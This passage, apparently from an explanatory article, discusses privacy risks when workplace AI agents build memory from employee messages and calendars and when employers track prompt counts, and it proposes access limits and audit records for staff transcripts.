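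Automatic memory raises a similar problem. Ramp's Glass builds it partly from an employee's messages and calendar, which can reveal medical appointments, friendships at work or a search for another job. Messages also contain information about colleagues who never chose to have an agent store it. Employees should be able to see and correct the memory, and to exclude a calendar or channel from it. In the EU, they also have a legal right to ask for a copy of the personal data the company holds about them.

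Companies can easily turn these records into measures of performance. Anthropic's administrator tools count each employee's daily sessions, messages, completed actions and uses of skills. Ramp already ranks people by their AI use, which it also discusses in performance reviews. Lu and colleagues plan to sort prompts into categories to show a company what its staff use AI for. They say this will make personal use visible and help distinguish an employee with a side business from one who is stealing data.

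Employers can reasonably look for data theft and check whether an expensive product is useful, but prompt counts are a poor guide to how well someone works. An employee who solves a problem with one careful request looks less active than a colleague who needs 15 attempts. Once people know managers watch the count, they can raise it with pointless requests. Those who fear being judged may move awkward questions to a private account that the company can't see or protect.

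A company can investigate incidents without giving managers access to everyone's prompts. It could give managers totals for whole teams and let only a small security group open individual transcripts, with a written reason and a record of each search. It could also promise not to use prompts in performance reviews, and have employee representatives check who has opened the transcripts. An investigator could still find out why the printer's money went astray, but the clerk's manager could not browse her other conversations.
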